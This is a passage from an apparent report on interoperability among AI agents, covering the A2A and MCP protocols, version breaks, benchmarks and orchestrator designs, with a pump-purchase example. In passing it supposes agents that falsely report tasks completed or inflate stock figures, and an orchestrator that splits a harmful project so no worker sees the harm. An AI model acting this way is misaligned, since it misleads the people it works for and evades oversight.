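Systems can work together to different degrees. In 2003 Andreas Tolk and James Muguira set out levels of interoperability for engineers connecting military simulations. Tolk's later version has six levels above no connection.

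| Level | What the systems share | In the pump purchase |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical | A channel that carries data | The order reaches the sales agent |
| 2. Syntactic | A data format | The sales agent finds a valid date in the "deadline" field |
| 3. Semantic | The meaning of the data | Both agents take the date to be the day of arrival |
| 4. Pragmatic | Knowledge of how each side uses the data | The orchestrator knows that a confirmation reserves stock |
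| 5. Dynamic | Knowledge of how the exchange changes each side over time | Both agents know that cancelling costs money once the lorry is loaded |
| 6. Conceptual | Compatible assumptions about the world | Both systems treat the order as a single delivery, not a running supply contract |

The first three levels are connection, format and meaning. The higher levels mostly concern what effect each side expects a message to have. Each level depends on the ones below it, but reaching one doesn't guarantee the next. In the misunderstanding about Friday, the two agents had reached only level 2.

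Failures at the first two levels are more likely between vendors, since a single vendor can build all its agents to one format. Failures at the higher levels also occur between copies of one model, as when the two maze agents read coordinates in opposite orders. A standard for connection and format therefore mainly prevents failures that are more likely when vendors are mixed, and leaves those that can occur in any group of agents.

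### One order through A2A

If the orchestrator has never dealt with this supplier, it first fetches the sales agent's card from a standard location on the supplier's website. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires the card to list the agent's skills, its version and the kinds of data it handles. The card must also give at least one address, with the message format and A2A version used there. This keeps the orchestrator from calling an old address or sending a message that the sales agent can't parse.

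The vendor writes the skill descriptions, and A2A cannot check that they are true, so they can mislead the orchestrator, as such descriptions did in EAIR's routing test. An optional signature on the agent card shows only that nobody has altered the card. The card also has no standard field for the model behind the agent, so a vendor could change the model without changing the agent's version number.

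The card also states how callers must identify themselves, for example with an API key or through OAuth. The manufacturer obtains its credential from the supplier separately, and the sales agent must check it on every request. This stops strangers from ordering in the manufacturer's name and one customer from reading another's orders. But the sales agent can't learn from the credential who at the manufacturer asked for the pumps, or that finance must approve the payment. Eon's account for the Agentic AI Foundation says the company had to add its users' identities itself.

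Next, the orchestrator sends the order as text, a file or structured data. A2A sets exact rules for its own fields. For example, the time stamp on a task's status must use a fixed format and Coordinated Universal Time. A2A sets no such rules for the order's content, such as "Deadline: Friday".

The sales agent can reply immediately or open a task, which has its own ID and moves through defined states. Each state helps with some failures but not others.

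| Task state | What it helps to prevent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Working | The orchestrator takes silence for consent | Whether the work will finish in time |
| Input required | The sales agent guesses a missing detail | Whether the sales agent notices that a detail is missing |
| Authorisation required | The sales agent acts without a permission it knows it needs | Whether the permission it then receives covers this order |
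| Rejected or failed | The orchestrator waits for an order that nobody is processing | Who must now find other pumps |
| Completed | The orchestrator keeps waiting after the work has ended | Whether the sales agent did what the orchestrator wanted |

The sales agent sets these states itself. If it treats booking the order as its task, it can report "completed" on Monday, while the pumps are still in the warehouse. An orchestrator that takes "completed" to mean "delivered" might then release the payment days too early.

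A lost connection can also cause a duplicate order. Suppose the orchestrator sends the order, loses the connection before the reply arrives and sends the order again. Each message has an ID that the sales agent can use to recognise duplicates, but A2A makes this check optional. Without it, the supplier may book the order twice, for a total of 400 pumps.

The orchestrator may also miss status messages while it is disconnected. If one of them included the fact that freight costs extra, the orchestrator might never receive that information. The specification therefore warns against relying on messages for critical information. Agents should return results as *artifacts*, which are outputs attached to the task.

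The sales agent's final artifact is a quote for €48,500. The orchestrator can parse it and match it to the right task, but A2A's standard fields don't show whether the price includes freight or where the stock figure came from.

Companies can add such definitions through an *extension*, a named set of extra fields and rules. A trade association could publish one in which "deadline" always means arrival. But only the agent that receives requests can make an extension compulsory. If the orchestrator asks for an extension that the sales agent doesn't support, the sales agent should ignore it and carry on, unless its own card marks the extension as required. A2A software should also ignore fields it doesn't recognise. This helps old and new versions work together, but an agent can then ignore a delivery condition in an unfamiliar field without reporting an error. The orchestrator should therefore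 check the sales agent's card for the extension and refuse to order if it is missing.

### How MCP differs

With MCP, the calling agent chooses each step. To check the manufacturer's own stock, the orchestrator picks a tool, supplies a part number in the format the tool requires and gets back the quantity in stock. With A2A, the calling agent hands over a whole job, and the other agent decides how to do it. The sales agent might use MCP to query the warehouse and the price list before it quotes, and the orchestrator would see neither query.

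An MCP tool can define its inputs strictly, for example by rejecting letters in a quantity field. This prevents more format errors than sending another agent a free-text request. Agents can still misinterpret correctly formatted data. For example, a stock level of 200 pumps might include some that the supplier has already promised to someone else.

A2A and MCP are often used together. A2A agents typically call MCP servers to do their work, according to Ghumare's developer guide *A2A v1.0* (2026). Rijo reports that the advertising industry body IAB Tech Lab has built example agents for buying and selling that mainly use MCP, with A2A for conversational queries.

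### When agents use different versions

A common standard can itself break a workflow when it changes. A2A's maintainers froze version 1.0 on 12 March 2026. It moved the agent's web address, which had its own field in the version 0.3 agent card, into a list of interfaces. It also renamed the task states and removed the label that marked part of a message as text or a file. At AGNTCon+MCPCon Europe in September 2026, two maintainers described the breaking changes as unavoidable.

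*The A2A 1.0 Milestone*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes a test of all six pairings of old and new client and server software. The client is the agent that makes a request, and the server is the agent that answers it.

| | Server on 0.3 | Server on 1.0, default settings | Server on 1.0, with 0.3 support switched on |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Client on 0.3** | Works | Fails | Works |
| **Client on 1.0** | Works | Works | Works |

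The one failure occurred when the old client couldn't find the address in the new agent card and stopped with an error before sending anything. Ghumare describes an error that occurs later in the exchange, when the server rejects the version, but the client gets an error in both cases. The server's owner can prevent the failure by listing both versions in the card and turning on support for 0.3, which is off by default.

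The test checked only connection and format. The client asked about the role of protocols in an "agentic economy". The agent replied "Hello from A2A Agent", as it would have to any question, and the test counted this as a success.

All six pairings also used the project's own Python software. Other software moved to 1.0 at different times and in different ways:

- **.NET.** Microsoft updated its agent framework in April 2026, as *A2A v1 Is Here* (2026) announced.
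- **Java.** The developers of the first 1.0 release deliberately dropped compatibility with 0.3, as Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.0.0 Alpha1* explains. A later release, described in *A2A Java SDK 1.0.0 CR1 Released*, can serve both versions.
- **JavaScript.** The official kit reached 1.0 on 22 July, four months after the freeze, according to the second part of the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0* guide.
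- **Commercial platforms.** Vectara's *A2A Protocol* documentation still described version 0.3 in August. Documentation from Clix, another vendor, labels a format "V1" but keeps lower-case names for roles and task states, unlike the specification.

Some version problems don't produce an immediate error. Servers must treat a request with no version number as 0.3. A client that automatically falls back to 0.3 loses newer functions, such as listing its tasks, so an orchestrator that restarted and lost the ID of its pump order might have no way to find the order. Copies of agent cards can also go out of date. Google's Gemini Enterprise platform stores a copy when a company registers an agent, and someone has to update it after an upgrade.

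These breaks come from separate release schedules. If the supplier upgrades on Tuesday night and drops support for version 0.3, the manufacturer's orchestrator can stop working on Wednesday morning even though nobody at the manufacturer changed anything. Two teams in one company can have the same problem, but their company can set a common upgrade date.

### Who controls the standards

Google announced A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) merged into A2A in August 2025. In August 2026, A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which already hosted MCP. Ghumare dates the move to 17 August, and the project announced it on 27 August in *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026).

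The announcement presents the foundation's neutral governance as protection against control by a single vendor. This protection helps a company whose workflow would stop if a competitor rewrote the rules, but it doesn't ensure that members implement the rules correctly.

Google Cloud, Amazon and Microsoft have built A2A into their agent platforms, and ServiceNow, Salesforce, Atlassian and SAP use it to connect workflows across their products. As a result, many companies can use A2A without writing the software themselves. Rijo reports that by November 2026 the stable version was 1.0.1 and version 1.1 was a release candidate. Companies will therefore soon have another upgrade to coordinate.

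A2A and MCP also have rivals and neighbours. Branscombe (2026), in *The protocol proliferation problem*, lists several:

- Agentic Resource Discovery, from authors at Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face, for finding services
- AGNTCY, which began at Cisco, for agent discovery and identity
- Agent Network Protocol (ANP), a separate set of protocols for agents
- Agent Transport Protocol, a proposal to move agents' traffic off HTTP, the web's usual protocol

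Even the protocols' names can cause a semantic mismatch. "ACP" can mean IBM's protocol, a protocol that connects coding agents to editors, or OpenAI and Stripe's protocol for online shopping. A Forrester analyst quoted by Branscombe calls the competition among protocols a "land grab". Money is at stake because whoever controls how agents find services can influence which services they find.

Official standards bodies are at an earlier stage. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which covers industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST also consulted on how companies should identify agents and control what those agents may do. Its standards are generally voluntary, so a supplier could ignore them unless a law or customer required them.

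### What ProtocolBench measured

A company choosing between protocols can consult *ProtocolBench* (Du, Su and colleagues, 2026), which compared A2A, IBM's ACP, ANP and Agora, a protocol for decentralised networks of agents. The tests changed only the protocol and kept the model, instructions and tasks the same.

In a speed test, one coordinator and four workers processed 1,000 entries. In a recovery test, eight agents answered questions while the researchers shut down three of them every two minutes and later let them rejoin. In a third test, a planner divided questions about documents among a small team.

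| Protocol | Average response time | Questions answered before failures | Questions answered after failures | Recovery time | Document tasks completed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACP | 9.66 s | 14.76% | 13.64% | 8.05 s | 5.25 |
| A2A | 9.70 s | 14.74% | 14.57% | 8.00 s | 9.29 |
| ANP | 11.36 s | 14.88% | 12.94% | 8.00 s | 7.28 |
| Agora | 13.14 s | 14.91% | 12.12% | 8.00 s | 6.27 |

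ACP and A2A were about equally fast, and both were clearly faster than the other two. The fastest protocol finished the entries in 40 minutes and the slowest in 55. The gap depended on the software as much as on the standards. Encoding and decoding a message took at most 34 milliseconds, even with 32 workers, so most of the three-second difference must have come from other parts of the implementations.

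Du and colleagues report that A2A preserved 98.85% of its performance after failures, but its success rate was only 14.74% before the failures and 14.57% after. They treat this rate as a rough sign that agents could still communicate, not as a measure of accuracy. Recovery times hardly differed and included a fixed two-second restart delay.

A2A's advantage is largest on the document tasks, but those results are only averages, with no margin of error. They also fit poorly with the cross-boundary study led by Salesforce, where changing the transport did not systematically change outcomes. Du and colleagues suggest that A2A's simple, turn-based messages suit a planner that hands out work. Other tasks might favour a different protocol.

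ANP and Agora covered all five security protections the researchers examined, while A2A and ACP lacked built-in protection against weakened encryption settings and eavesdropping on a tunnelled connection. Companies can add both protections to A2A.

In ProtocolBench, Du and colleagues wrote each team's workflow once and ran it on the same model under every protocol, so no agent had a different vendor's conventions or a different owner's interests. The benchmark therefore didn't test whether agents understood each other. The failures it recorded were crashes, which are easier to detect than an error such as a wrong delivery date.

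The team also built a router that chooses a protocol for each part of a workflow and translates between them. Routing and translation took an average of 0.8 milliseconds per message. But the translator only converts the format. If the orchestrator used A2A and the freight agent used ANP, the translator would pass along "€2,100, two lorries" unchanged, and the message would still be ambiguous. ANP's stronger encryption also wouldn't extend to the A2A side of the link.

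### Earlier languages that defined meaning

Researchers tried to standardise the meaning of agents' messages in the 1990s. KQML, which came out of a US research programme, labelled each message with its purpose, such as telling or asking. FIPA-ACL, from an industry group called the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, gave each type of message a formal definition. An agent s could "inform" an agent r of a statement p only if

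B_s(p) ∧ ¬B_s(O_r(p))

B_s(p) means that the sender s believes p, and O_r(p) means that the receiver r already has an opinion on p, even an uncertain one. The sender therefore had to believe p and not believe that the receiver already had an opinion on it. The message was meant to make the receiver believe p too. Formal definitions of KQML's messages also came to rely on agents' beliefs.

Munindar Singh argued in *Agent Communication Languages* (1998) that a standard requiring agents to report only what they believe is impossible to enforce. If a sales agent reports 200 pumps when there are 140, it has broken the rule only if it didn't believe the figure, and outsiders can't see what it believed. Singh noted that agents from different vendors still couldn't talk to one another, despite years of work on agent communication languages. Michael Wooldridge argued the same year that even access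 to an agent's code might not make enforcement possible, because there was no general method for working out what an arbitrary program believes.

Singh proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. A supplier that sent "Confirmed" would then be committing to deliver 200 pumps by Friday, and anyone with the messages and the delivery record could check whether it had done so. The parties would still have to agree on what counts as delivery.

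Singh's objection still holds even though language models can now say what they believe, because a company has no reliable way to check that the statement matches the belief. A2A avoids this problem by defining messages and tasks without reference to beliefs, but it also has no rules for commitments. If an agent reports a task as completed or writes "confirmed" in a message, A2A doesn't specify what the agent's principal then owes.

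### Certified health records

Health care offers evidence of what happens when many vendors adopt a detailed standard. US hospitals and doctors received federal payments for using certified record systems, and from 2014 those systems had to exchange patient summaries in a format called C-CDA. C-CDA specified medical codes as well as document layout, so it did more than A2A does to help systems interpret data the same way.

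For *Are Meaningful Use Stage 2 certified EHRs ready for interoperability?*, D'Amore, Mandel and colleagues (2014) contacted 107 organisations and collected 91 sample documents from 21 products. They checked the documents by hand and with software, including a validator used for certification, and asked vendors how they had interpreted the specification.

A study of medical documents from different vendors' products recorded 615 errors and differences in how the products expressed data, and grouped the main obstacles into 11 areas. Some products put wrong data in a field or misused a medical code. Others made different choices where the standard allowed several, such as whether to include optional information. A program could therefore have trouble reading two documents in the same way even when both followed the standard. The total of 615 mixes errors with permitted differences, so it isn't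 an error rate. The vendors took part voluntarily, so the rest of the market may have been better or worse.

D'Amore and colleagues studied the question again in 2018, using sample documents from 52 products certified to a newer version of the standard. They found progress but also remaining problems with data quality, and concluded that certification should test more than whether a document follows the format's rules.

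*Quantitating and assessing interoperability between electronic health records* (Bernstam, Warner and colleagues, 2022) compared how 68 cancer treatment sites, using record systems from five vendors, recorded six medicines and six laboratory tests. On an interoperability scale from 0 to 1, pairs of sites with the same vendor's system averaged 0.68 and pairs with different vendors' systems averaged 0.22, even though accepted standards existed for all 12 items.

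That is good evidence that differences in meaning can be much larger between vendors than within one vendor's products. However, 12 items are a small sample, and differences between the sites could explain part of the gap. Even sites with the same product often disagreed because each had set it up differently. Language-model agents may handle unfamiliar codes better than the fixed programs that normally read these records, but they may also guess where a fixed program would stop with an error.

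### What a standard can save

The usual argument for standards is that each agent needs only one implementation instead of a custom link to every other agent. Without a standard, n agents that must all exchange messages with each other need n(n − 1)/2 custom links, one for every pair. A standard reduces this to n implementations, so 30 agents need 30 implementations instead of 435 links.

The formula overstates the saving when most agents never exchange messages with each other. In the pump purchase, the orchestrator needs only three links, to the sales, freight and payment agents. The supplier gains more from a standard, since without one it might need a separate link for each of a hundred customers. In both cases, the standard saves work on connection and format, but agents can still interpret the same term differently. If all 30 agents had their own meaning for "deadline", up to 435 pairs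 could still need to resolve the difference.

A standard also gives companies a fixed place to enforce checks. The payment agent can refuse any request without a valid credential, or reject an order that doesn't specify whether the price includes freight. Proposals for signed limits and shared task IDs depend on this fixed place, because every agent along the way must be able to find the limits and IDs. A format standard can therefore help with failures of authority and attribution, though it can't prevent them alone.

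### Fixing meaning in advance

One objection is that no committee can foresee every meaning companies will need. A standard could define "deadline", but a new product or contract would soon need a term the standard lacks. Adding options would accommodate more companies but also let them describe the same thing in different ways, as happened with the health records.

Agora, which Marro, La Malfa and colleagues proposed in 2024, lets agents create a protocol for a need that nobody foresaw. The agents negotiate in ordinary language and write down the format they agree on. Later messages refer to that document by a hash, so each side can confirm that it is using the same text. The agents can still interpret the text differently, as people do with contracts.

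The objection is also weaker for terms that recur in most orders, such as currency, units, time zones, included charges and the difference between dispatch and arrival. These terms change slowly, and misunderstanding them causes expensive mistakes. A standard that covered only these terms would have prevented the misunderstanding about Friday if both agents had followed it.

### Making others comply

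Standards bodies can rarely ensure that companies follow their standards. NASA paid for the Mars Climate Orbiter's software, but the software it received didn't follow the specification. Makers of health record software needed certification for their customers to receive federal money, and their products still differed. The A2A project has neither contracts nor public money to offer, and a vendor that implements A2A badly can keep its agent online.

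If the manufacturer is a large customer, it could require its regular suppliers to support an extension for delivery terms, much as big retailers have required their suppliers to accept orders electronically. That would narrow its choice of suppliers, and a small manufacturer might find that no supplier agreed. With a new supplier, the orchestrator can only check the agent card and refuse to order if the card doesn't list the extension.

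## Whether a central orchestrator reduces failures

A standard gives each delivery date and price a fixed place in a message, but it doesn't require anyone to check that the date, price and freight bill fit together. A company can give that job to an orchestrator. The pump purchase has had an orchestrator all along, and the manufacturer still overspent, missed deliveries and paid twice for freight. So whether an orchestrator reduces failures depends on what it does with the messages it receives and how much authority it has over the other agents.

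### What an orchestrator does in each cycle

An orchestrator splits a job into parts, assigns each part to an agent, then collects, checks and merges the results. If something is missing or wrong, it starts another round. Each step could prevent some of the failures described so far, but it can also cause failures.

| Step | Failure it could stop | How the orchestrator could get it wrong |
|---|---|---|
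| Split | Nobody is responsible for a requirement, such as the €50,000 limit on pumps and freight together | It leaves a condition out of one part, or divides a harmful project so that no worker sees the harm |
| Assign | Two agents both buy replacement pumps, or neither does | It chooses an agent because of a confident self-description |
| Collect | Two agents reply to each other forever, or one takes silence for consent | It goes ahead before an important reply arrives |
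| Check | A false stock figure becomes the basis for the freight booking | It accepts the figure without asking for the stock record |
| Merge | The fitters come on Friday and the pumps on Monday | Its summary drops a doubt or a limit |

For example, an orchestrator that collected both quotes before accepting either would have detected the earlier €600 overspend in time to request a cheaper offer. The sales and freight agents could not have done this, because neither had the other's price or the spending limit.

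Without an orchestrator, the sales agent tells the freight agent directly when to collect the pumps. Four agents that all talk to each other have six links, compared with three if one of them is the orchestrator and the others talk only to it. But a message from the sales agent to the freight agent then takes two handoffs instead of one, and the orchestrator may shorten it before passing it on.

*When Does Hierarchy Help?* (2026), a benchmark of coordination in industrial scheduling, describes a central coordinator as a controller that gathers information from the whole system and computes joint decisions. A factory can have such a controller, but in the pump purchase no agent has all the information, because the supplier and the haulier keep their records private.

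### A comparison across 260 configurations

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared teams that had an orchestrator with teams that did not. The study first appeared in December 2025, and the team later revised it. It covers 260 configurations, each combining a model, a benchmark and one of five arrangements:

- **Single agent.** One agent does the whole task.
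- **Independent.** Three agents work separately, and an aggregator joins their answers without comparing them.
- **Decentralised.** Three agents discuss the task with one another over three rounds.
- **Centralised.** An orchestrator directs three workers for up to five rounds, and the workers don't talk to each other.
- **Hybrid.** An orchestrator directs the workers, who can also exchange some messages directly.

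The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every arrangement had the same tools and task instructions. A single agent got more reasoning steps than each member of a team, so that a team could not do better just by using more compute. Compute was matched imperfectly, since single agents achieved about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as centralised teams.

The table shows the average share of tasks each arrangement solved.

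| Benchmark | Single agent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | 32.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

Centralised teams made the largest gain over a single agent, scoring 63.1% on financial analysis compared with 34.9%, a relative increase of 80.8%. Independent teams had the largest loss, a relative decrease of 70.0% on the Minecraft tasks, of which they solved 17.0%.

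The run records suggest why the two tasks came out so differently. In the financial task, one worker could read news and regulatory material while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. The orchestrator then combined three useful reports. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. The orchestrator split this work among three workers, though only the one that did the crafting was necessary, and the other two used up the team's budget on messages.

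Kim and colleagues found little sign that teams with a central orchestrator do better than teams whose agents talk directly, although companies often choose an orchestrator because they expect it to. Centralised teams did better on two benchmarks and decentralised teams on four. Averaged over all six, centralised teams solved 44.0% of tasks and decentralised teams 46.1%. Some of the differences could easily be due to chance, especially on the software and command-line benchmarks, which had only 20 tasks each. The researchers later tested three newer models on web research. GPT-5.2 solved 48% of tasks with or without an orchestrator, Gemini 3.0 Pro did better without one (50% versus 44%) and Gemini 3.0 Flash did better with one (48% versus 40%).

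The orchestrator seemed to reduce some kinds of error. Failures to use facts that an agent had already established occurred at a rate of 8.3% in centralised teams and 11.2% in decentralised ones, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% at baseline. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and clashing assignments, occurred at a rate of 1.8% in centralised teams, 3.2% in decentralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which combine an orchestrator with direct messages between workers. Adding direct messages to an orchestrator thus made coordination worse, perhaps because the workers, like the crew over Überlingen, had two sources of instructions.

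The study's best-supported result is that teams help less when a single agent already does well. Adding agents tended to reduce performance when a single agent's success rate was above about 45%. Since agents in late 2026 are much stronger than the ones tested, a company with a task that one agent can do should probably let one agent do it. That isn't possible for the pump purchase, because no single agent can see the supplier's stock, book the haulier's lorry and move the manufacturer's money, so the useful comparison is between using an orchestrator and having the agents deal directly with each other.

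### What "error amplification" measured

The study's best-known numbers seem to favour orchestrators much more strongly.

| Arrangement | Error amplification |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 |
| Centralised | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 |
| Independent | 17.2 |

Single agents failed on more than half the tasks, so even a team that failed on every task would have failed less than twice as often. The figure of 17.2 therefore cannot mean that independent teams failed 17 times as often as a single agent.

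Kim and colleagues estimated these factors from the tokens in the run records, as a measure of the extra work that failures between agents caused. They also defined a simpler measure:

task-level amplification = (team's failure rate) / (single agent's failure rate)

They put this ratio at only about 1.1 to 1.3, so a high factor in the table can occur with a small difference in results. A team may spend many messages on a mistake and still correct it, or it may fail a task that a single agent would also have failed.

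The researchers then tested whether amplification helped predict success, alongside the model's ability, the number of tools, the number of agents and several measures of coordination. Neither amplification (p = 0.66) nor its combination with the number of tools (p = 0.33) was a significant predictor. Its combination with the single agent's success rate was significant (p = 0.022), which suggests that amplification does more damage on tasks a single agent handles well. But the team tested 19 predictors, and this one was not among the three that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

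The test was also weak. The researchers used one amplification factor per arrangement for every benchmark, so the analysis had only five values. It could hardly separate the effect of amplification from other differences between the arrangements. The gap between 4.4 and 7.8 is consistent with orchestrators catching mistakes, but it is poor evidence that a company would get more correct results by adding an orchestrator.

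### Teams that mixed models

In nearly all the configurations, every agent in a team ran on the same model. Kim and colleagues also ran 13 mixed teams on the web research benchmark, seven of them with an orchestrator.

| Orchestrator | Workers | Tasks solved | Points below a team using only the stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 nano | 19% | 15 |
| GPT-5 nano | GPT-5 | 21% | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 37% | 6 |
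| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 18% | 19 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | 17% | 20 |

Within each vendor's models, a weak orchestrator with strong workers did slightly better than a strong orchestrator with weak workers. A company that can afford only one strong model might therefore do better to use it for the workers than for the orchestrator, at least on this kind of task. The Claude results are less certain than the others because the paper gives the baseline as 32% in one place and 43% in another, and both mixed teams did better than the lower figure.

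Only the last row mixes vendors. Both of its models were strong, yet the team had the lowest score of the seven. That fits the idea that an orchestrator works less well with another vendor's agents. But this is only one configuration, and the researchers did not try the reverse pairing, with GPT-5 directing Gemini. The six mixed-model teams without an orchestrator scored about two points higher on average than teams using only the stronger model, but none of the six combined vendors. So the study can't show whether direct discussion works better than an orchestrator when vendors differ.

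### How reliable the orchestrator must be

An orchestrator catches other agents' errors but makes some of its own. In the earlier example with four handoffs and a 5% error rate at each, 18.5% of unchecked runs contained an error. Suppose an orchestrator catches 60% of these errors but ruins a share h of runs, for instance by misreading the order. It is worth having only if it increases the share of runs that finish without an uncaught error.

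1. Without checks, a run stays clean if all four handoffs do: 0.95⁴ = 81.45%.
2. With checks, only 2% of handoffs pass on an error, so the handoffs stay clean in 0.98⁴ = 92.24% of runs.
3. The orchestrator must also not ruin the run, which leaves (1 − h) × 92.24%.
4. The orchestrator helps if (1 − h) × 92.24% > 81.45%, so 1 − h must be above 88.3%.

The orchestrator therefore reduces failures only if it ruins fewer than about 11.7% of runs. In general, with error rate p, catch rate c and n handoffs, the limit is

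h < 1 − ((1 − p) / (1 − p(1 − c)))ⁿ

This calculation keeps the earlier formula's assumptions and also assumes that the orchestrator's faults are independent of the other agents' errors. The seemingly generous limit of 11.7% shrinks quickly under more realistic assumptions.

| Change to the example | The orchestrator may ruin at most |
|---|---|
| None | 11.7% of runs |
| Its checks catch 30% of errors instead of 60% | 6.1% |
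| Passing messages through the centre turns four handoffs into eight | 4.3% |
| Agents that deal directly would catch 40% of errors themselves | 4.0% |
| The error rate at each handoff is 1% instead of 5% | 2.4% |

The last row matters most as agents improve. When the workers seldom make mistakes, an orchestrator has few to catch, and its own faults matter more. An orchestrator that runs on the same model as the workers will improve at about the same time they do, so it may stay within the limit, but a cheap model coordinating strong agents may exceed it.

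Nobody appears to have measured h for a workflow between companies. In EAIR's routing test, the orchestrator chose the wrong reviewer in most runs. Ma and colleagues designed the task to expose that fault, but an orchestrator with a similar failure rate would do more harm than good.

### When new agents join

An orchestrator that works well with four agents may work less well with fifteen. Ke, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *EvoHarnessBench*, tested this by adding specialist agents in stages. In the main part of the test, agents handled tasks for customer service, personnel and IT departments. Each specialist could use the tools for one kind of record, such as users or incidents. By the last stage, each department had 15 to 18 specialists, and most tasks needed several of them.

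Three of the systems they compared had different ways of coordinating the specialists:

| System | Coordination | Tasks passed | Average score, with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LegoMem | An orchestrator splits the task into two to five parts and gives each to a named specialist | 13.3% | 44.7 |
| DeLM | No orchestrator; up to three workers take parts from a shared list | 14.2% | 53.7 |
| G-Memory | A router chooses specialists, using a record of earlier choices | 18.2% | 55.1 |

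The difference in tasks passed between LegoMem and DeLM is too small to mean much, though DeLM got noticeably more partial credit. DeLM also took nearly twice as long and used about 50% more tokens. G-Memory, which has a central router, did best of the three, while LegoMem, also a central design, did worst. This suggests that the details of the design matter more than whether there is a centre. The systems also store and reuse experience differently, and Ke and colleagues did not separate the effect of that from the effect of coordination. DeLM's agents don't quite deal with each other directly either, because they share a list and a workspace instead of sending each other messages.

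Some systems called newly added specialists more reliably than older ones when a task needed them. LegoMem called 80.0% of the needed new specialists and 72.6% of the older ones, and DeLM called 89.5% of the new and 87.6% of the older. G-Memory showed the opposite pattern, with 86.8% of the new and 90.6% of the older. Calls to irrelevant specialists were a clearer problem. On personnel tasks, they rose from 5.1% to 24.7% of G-Memory's calls as the pool grew.

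Adding agents could also break tasks that had worked before. On the enterprise tasks, this usually happened because a lead agent stopped calling specialists it had used successfully, rather than because the new ones distracted it. In the pump purchase, the manufacturer's orchestrator might stop requesting approval from finance after five more hauliers are connected. On a second, harder set of tasks, the paper gives two figures for the fall in a lead agent's success on earlier tasks, 34.7% and 46.4%. The agent was passing only about one in twenty of the harder tasks, so a few tasks could account for most of the fall. Claude Code, tested separately with Sonnet 4.6, lost much less when it could see every specialist instead of only the ones a task needed. Its pass rate fell from 11.0% to 10.6% on the enterprise tasks and from 16.9% to 15.3% on the harder ones.

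Even when lead agents had called every specialist a task needed, 78% to 86% of their attempts failed. Those failures must have come from what the lead asked for, what the specialists did, or how the lead combined the results.

The three systems in the table all ran on GPT-5, so these results don't measure the effect of mixing vendors. GPT-5 is also well behind the best models of late 2026, which would probably have higher pass rates.

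### Future Combat Systems

The US Army tried central integration on a far larger scale with Future Combat Systems, which it launched in 2003. The programme was meant to replace most of the Army's combat vehicles and equipment with a family of systems linked by a new information network. It included 14 major weapon systems, depended on as many as 170 other systems and programmes, and required building about 100 network interfaces.

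According to *Defense Acquisitions* (2007), a report by the US Congress's audit agency (GAO), the Army did not think it could run Future Combat Systems itself. It lacked people and network skills, and its branches found it hard to work across their boundaries. It therefore hired Boeing as lead systems integrator, with SAIC assisting. Boeing would help to define the system, choose the suppliers and make the parts work together. Future Combat Systems had an integrator from the start of development, unlike HealthCare.gov, which later launched without one.

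The programme failed anyway, and the Pentagon cancelled it in 2009. In GAO testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Francis (2009, *Defense Acquisitions*) judged that the Army could not have completed it with reasonable time, money and technology. By 2009 the Army had spent about 60% of the planned development money but had reached only the preliminary design. The software estimate had grown from 33 million lines of code to more than 114 million, and the vehicles had grown from 19 tons to 29, too heavy for the transport aircraft meant to carry them.

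Immature technology and a short schedule were bigger causes than Boeing's role. Only 40% of the critical technologies were close to ready in 2003, and the first schedule allowed about five and a half years for everything, less than the Army usually needs for one weapon. A better integrator could not have made up for that. Francis also credits the arrangement with letting the Army veto Boeing's choice of subcontractors and learn more about them than it usually does.

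Still, a company with an orchestrator would recognise some of the difficulties. The network depended on two radio and communications programmes outside Future Combat Systems, and their delays held up everything that needed them. Boeing could plan around the delays but had no power to end them. With Boeing as the integrator, the Army also had no direct contract with the companies that built the equipment, which made it more dependent on the information Boeing passed on.

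The contract gave Boeing little reason to care about the final result. It paid Boeing's costs plus a fee of up to 15% for its best efforts. GAO calculated that Boeing could collect over 80% of the costs and fee by the main design review, although most cost growth in weapons programmes comes after that review. An orchestrator's vendor is in a similar position if it charges for each task the orchestrator completes, whether or not the pumps arrive.

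### What an orchestrator can't see or command

An orchestrator relies on what another company's agents report about that company's work, so a false stock figure can mislead it as easily as any other agent. But unlike an agent that sees only one link, it receives reports from both sides of a deal and can compare them. If the supplier reports 200 pumps ready for collection and the haulier reports picking up 140, one of them is wrong. The orchestrator can also ask for the stock record before it pays, though lead agents in the cross-boundary study often did not ask. Comparing reports helps only when the two companies hold separate evidence. If the haulier copied a false figure from the supplier, the reports will match.

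The manufacturer's orchestrator also cannot command the supplier's agent, which may give another customer priority. The orchestrator has some leverage because it can withhold the order or the payment and go to a competitor. This works well for ordinary pumps with many suppliers, but badly for a part that only one company makes, or on Thursday afternoon, when it is too late to buy elsewhere.

The orchestrator has full authority only over the manufacturer's own payment agent, where it could have stopped several of the earlier failures.

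### One place for faults and power

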